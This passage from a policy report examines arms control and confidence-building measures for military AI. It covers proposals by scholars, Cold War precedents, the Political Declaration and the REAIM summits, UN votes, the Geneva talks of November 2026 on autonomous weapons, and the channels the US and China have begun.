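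Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise. Members might require watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets and charge governments more for compliant products. Vaynman and Volpe are building on their earlier research by trying to move AI out of the dead zone instead of accepting that it belongs there.

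American policy has since moved the other way, as the Pentagon's 30-day goal for deploying new commercial models makes military and civilian AI more alike. After Anthropic's exclusion, an American company might hesitate to join a cartel that restricted what it could sell to the armed forces. The cartel would also need Chinese members to be of much use, and their government would have to let them accept standards written partly by Americans.

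Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat on an agreement while American courts and officials enforced it at home. They also argue that China would gain if everyone slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to move as fast as it can and to deny China and its allies chips, software and talent. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the verification argument, though they edited it.

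Their historical argument is strongest on enforcement. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War, and the other powers knew but did little. This fits Coe and Vaynman's evidence that British and French officials thought the inspections of Germany had worked while they lasted. An August paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, adds that the US government tends to overlook violations to protect an agreement.

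Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state responds when it discovers cheating. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent chance of success, monitoring had to detect cheating 22 per cent of the time. If the other state withdraws the reward only half the time after discovering cheating, the required detection rate rises to 69 per cent. If it does so only 30 per cent of the time, even perfect monitoring is not enough. A treaty on military AI would therefore need a credible response to violations as well as good inspections.

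An arms-control deal can serve both sides even if each hopes to gain more than the other, so the claim that China seeks an advantage does not rule one out. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that governments have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

Other scholars argue that hostile states can make useful agreements. An analysis on the defence and foreign policy website War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a state, such as a new leader, can create enough uncertainty to make rivals try an agreement. Rivals that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Neither work shows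 that such an agreement could cover software.

Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also depends on tracking chips. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They cite these cases to argue that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the same leaks weaken the export controls they recommend. They could fairly reply that leaky export controls still slow China down without its consent, whereas a treaty that only the United States obeyed could leave it worse off.

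That reply applies to limits on how capable a state's AI may become. It is much weaker against an exchange of sealed logs or a demonstration of firing hardware, because both states would remain free to build better models and either could end the arrangement at any time.

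## Confidence-building measures and international rules

Rivals that cannot agree to limit military AI may still agree to share more information about it. A defence ministry can publish how it tests its weapons, warn a foreign government when one malfunctions, compare methods with foreign testers, or accept rules that other states also accept. Each step makes a domestic safeguard useful to other states. Most of these steps are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and leave every state free to keep building weapons. They seldom require a government to open its software to inspectors, which avoids much of the conflict between monitoring and secrecy but often leaves a rival with little evidence beyond the other side's assurances.

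### The proposals of 2021

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described 13 possible confidence-building measures as ideas to examine and discussed the drawbacks of each. The table groups the measures and adds what states have done about them.

| Measure | A drawback | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Promote norms, stress testing in public, agree a code of conduct | Words ring hollow if conduct contradicts them | Tried, in a US-led declaration and a series of summits |
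| Unofficial talks between experts | They commit nobody | Tried, including between Americans and Chinese |
| Talks between armed forces | Hardest to hold when distrust is greatest | American and Chinese officials met in November 2026, on crises in general |
| Publish test procedures, agree test standards | A rival may learn to field better weapons | Some states publish policies; unofficial experts have agreed on practices |
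| Share civilian research on AI safety | The same | Partly tried, through international scientific reports |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | States will break them if it pays | No agreement made public |
| Mark systems to show how autonomous they are | Others may misread or distrust the marks | No agreement made public |
| Keep autonomous systems out of some areas | States may fear weakening their territorial claims | No agreement made public |
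| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | Rules out automatic retaliation | The US and China endorsed the principle in 2024 |
| Ban uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines | Some states may want them to survive a first strike | No agreement made public |

States have mostly tried the measures that commit them to the least. Publishing test procedures would commit them to slightly more. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with how the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to conduct them strictly but not sharing its own. A defense ministry could likewise explain who tests a weapon and who can reject it, while keeping the results secret.

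The untried measures would mostly govern how machines behave when they encounter each other. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. The drone had no crew and no weapons, so the two governments had time to settle the dispute. They might have much less time if a drone were armed and programmed to defend itself.

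Horowitz and Scharre suggest an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance, turns away or opens fire, but they cannot read its code, so a rule about behaviour is easier to check than one about software. However, a software update could change how the drone behaves overnight, so a year of good conduct is weaker evidence of what a drone will do next than of what a ship's captain will do.

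The most durable rules would be those that leave a state worse off for breaking them. For example, every state might declare that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If everyone believed this, a state that shot first at such a ship would start a fight it could have avoided. The ships would still have to tell an attack from an accident, which may be difficult.

Rules can fail when the incentive to ignore them is too strong, as happened with submarines in the First World War. Older law on capturing merchant ships depended on warships being able to stop and search them safely, but a submarine that surfaced to do so risked destruction. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule on marking drones could fail for a similar reason, because a commander planning a surprise attack would want to mark them as harmless.

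### What the Cold War measures achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. According to War on the Rocks (2026), American leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In October 2016, President Obama used it to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Leaders evidently found the hotline useful, though nobody can know what they would have done without it.

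The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is the closest precedent for rules about drones. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, pointed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. The agreement banned simulated attacks, restricted dangerous manoeuvres and set up signals for ships to announce what they were doing. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review complaints.

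Commonly cited US Navy figures put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year some time after the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a fall that large, but the thaw in relations in the early 1970s could explain part of it, and the navy did its own counting. CNAS refers only to the agreement's "perceived success", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim. The agreement also did not settle disputes over where ships could sail. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

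The United States and China have made similar agreements to the Soviet-American one, with less success. They signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998, but in April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot. They agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to patrol without colliding, whereas China objects to the American patrols themselves and may want them to carry some risk.

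Countries can keep to a limited rule even when they fight each other. China and India agreed in 1996 and 2005 to restrict the use of firearms near their disputed border. When their soldiers fought there in 2020, some died, but both sides generally avoided using guns, which probably kept the death toll down.

European states went furthest with notifications and inspections. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called on them to announce large exercises, and later agreements developed this into the Vienna Document, last updated in 2011. Its members exchange data on their forces each year and give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops. They must invite observers to exercises involving at least 13,000, and must normally accept up to three inspections a year. A member worried about another's unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

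Russia was avoiding these duties long before it abandoned them. It reported 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the threshold for observers, while Western governments thought the true number was much higher. It also often held snap drills, which the rules exempt from advance notice. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces on its border and said it received no answer. Russia invaded that month, and in 2023 it announced it would stop sharing the data.

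The Vienna Document could not have stopped Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Russia was not acting on a misunderstanding that a notification could have cleared up. But War on the Rocks points out that departures from an agreed routine can serve as a warning. A similar routine for military AI would take years to become useful in this way.

The record suggests that these measures help most when both sides want to avoid the same accident and each can see whether the other is complying, and much less when one side wants a confrontation.

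### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The most direct attempt to spread American safeguards abroad is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The US State Department launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, close to 60 states had endorsed it, including most American allies but not China or Russia.

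Much of the text resembles the Pentagon's policies. States should rigorously test military AI for well-defined uses throughout its life and make sure systems that keep learning do not lose critical safety features. They should review weapons for compliance with the law, have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences, and train operators to resist automation bias. They should also be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

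The declaration says that a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A state can therefore comply fully without showing anything to its legislature, its public or a rival. Endorsing states also agree to release "appropriate" information about their actions, but each decides what is appropriate. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it. The first version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped this.

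The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Such groups can help a small ministry that has never tested a machine-learning system. They do less for relations between rivals, because the states that worry each other most do not take part in them together.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported the series when it began.

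| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | A list of 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit. The Seoul blueprint was more specific than the call to action and covered human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text called for robust testing, clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It also encouraged states to share information about their national oversight, where national security allowed. None of the three texts is binding or provides for verification.

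Support fell as the texts became more detailed, but the detail may not be the cause. The American government changed between the second and third summits, and the new administration objects on principle to international regulation of AI. Even so, the United States and China, the two states whose rivalry matters most, both endorsed a vague text in 2023 but not a more specific one in 2026. A Chinese analyst could interpret the American absence the way Americans interpret China's absence from Seoul.

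### Votes at the United Nations

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but votes on them show which states support what. In November 2025 the assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the committee passed a general resolution by 166 votes to 5. The resolution urged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI and arranged a three-day exchange of views in 2026. This was probably the June meeting at which China's disarmament ambassador endorsed responsible use.

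The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegation said that the resolution, which set up three days of talks, risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

The second resolution, on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans, not machines, exercise ultimate control over the use of these weapons. The United States opposed this resolution too, though it had agreed to much the same principle with China a year earlier. Governments sometimes agree to a limit with a rival but reject a similar one when a majority of smaller states backs it.

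Autonomous weapons have been the subject of a yearly UN resolution since 2023. When the committee first voted, Russia and India voted against the resolution and China and Israel abstained, according to a United Nations summary. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, published counts of the next two votes in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The latest figures are in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

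| Year | For | Against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Completion of the elements of an instrument |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Negotiations on an instrument |

Support hardly changed even though the request became much more demanding, which suggests that the majority is firm. The opposition changed more. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 but joined Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea in opposing it in 2026. India, which voted against it in 2023, and China were not among the five opponents, though either may have abstained.

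### The weapons conference of November 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, and one bans blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled its legal nature. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with those elements.

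Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). On the first day of the talks, Russia objected to the agenda and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the members continued informally.

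*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. Løvold publishes a newsletter for Lex International and openly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafting is specific. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the operative parts of the proposal to mark them as disputed. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

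Under the draft as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Under the final decision, the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Both are right, but members that oppose binding rules now can still do so in 2028.

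Resistance to binding rules extended beyond the largest military powers. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted them, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Several of these states publish policies on responsible military AI and apparently prefer to keep control of them, as the United States does. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

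China has said for years that it could support a ban on some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it classed a weapon as "unacceptable" only if it was lethal, acted without any human control, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by accepting the ban. The ban would not cover ordinary autonomous drones, so a rival could infer little about Chinese intentions from China's support for it.

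A binding protocol would not necessarily solve the verification problem. The convention's existing protocols rely mainly on states to report on themselves. Earlier drafts from the expert group included legal reviews, testing, training and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. A treaty along those lines would require governments without a testing policy to write one. It would change less in the United States, where Directive 3000.09 already requires most of these measures, though the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting the directive.

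Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside forums that require consensus. States negotiated treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties led their members to destroy large stocks of weapons, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might save lives in many wars, but it would do little to calm a rivalry between two states outside it. Its members might also leave if a threatening neighbour stayed out.

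### What the United States and China have begun

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced several further steps around President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026.

As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the two sides would set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The next exchange of views would take place by November.

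The Chinese account was less specific. According to the version quoted in War on the Rocks, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and work together to prevent misuse. The commitment to an incident channel comes from the American account. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The September announcements describe plans, so they do not show whether the dialogue met on time or anyone has used the channel.

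The two countries could easily include testing practices in such a dialogue, and their specialists have already agreed unofficially on many of these practices. But the published terms call only for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which officials could hold without comparing any test procedures. As a modest start, each side could explain how it decides whether an updated model needs new tests, which would reveal little about any weapon.

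US and Chinese defence officials met in person in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post. The Pentagon said the participants discussed ways to exchange information quickly, but it gave no details of any agreement. China's foreign ministry had announced in September that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crises. The UA.News report does not mention AI.

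Earlier military contacts between the United States and China give reason for caution. The two militaries held similar talks by video in October 2020. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore it until November 2023. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have tended to treat contact as a favour they can withdraw, so they might cut off an AI channel in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

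Governments also have a reason not to report their own errors. Suppose a state's AI system causes an incident that its rival will notice with probability d. If the rival notices and hears no explanation, it retaliates 30 per cent of the time. If the state explains at once, the rival is certain to know about the incident but retaliates only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that retaliation does the state 100 units of harm and the embarrassment of admitting the error does 5. The expected harm is 0.3 × 100 × d, or 30d, from silence and 0.1 × 100 + 5, or 15, from reporting, so reporting is worthwhile only if d is above 50 per cent.

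With these invented figures, the governments would use the channel mainly to report incidents that the rival had probably already seen. These reports would still be useful, because an explanation reduces the risk of retaliation. But the governments would keep near-misses secret, even though both sides could learn the most from them. They could make reporting less damaging to themselves by keeping the messages confidential, or agree in advance on kinds of incident that each must always report.

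There is no direct evidence that the false intelligence report about a Chinese cargo ship prompted the proposal for a channel. CNN revealed the near-miss on 18 September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promoted the channel in meetings with Chinese officials that same weekend. But he gave a more general reason, that the world's two leading AI powers should move from "opaque to more transparency". The near-miss had happened in the spring, so some officials had known about it for months. War on the Rocks cites it as an example of the danger but does not say that it led to the proposal, and ideas for such a channel are much older. The publicity may have helped the proposal win support, but there is no direct evidence of that either.

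The channel might not have helped with the ship in any case. American officers believed the false report, so they did not know they had an error to disclose. They could have asked China what the ship was carrying, but the question would have warned the crew that a boarding was likely, and the officers might not have believed the answer. The internal check that exposed the mistake did not depend on China.

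The broadest and least formal promise is that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. President Trump and Xi agreed to this at a meeting in China, according to remarks by Bessent to CNBC that VOA reported in November. No written statement from the talks included it. Taken literally, the promise would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons and might rule out some weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching on a machine that selects targets itself.

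Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the two leaders on the need for clear limits on which decisions belong to people. Trump and Xi have not published any such limits. The same month that Bessent described their understanding, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.
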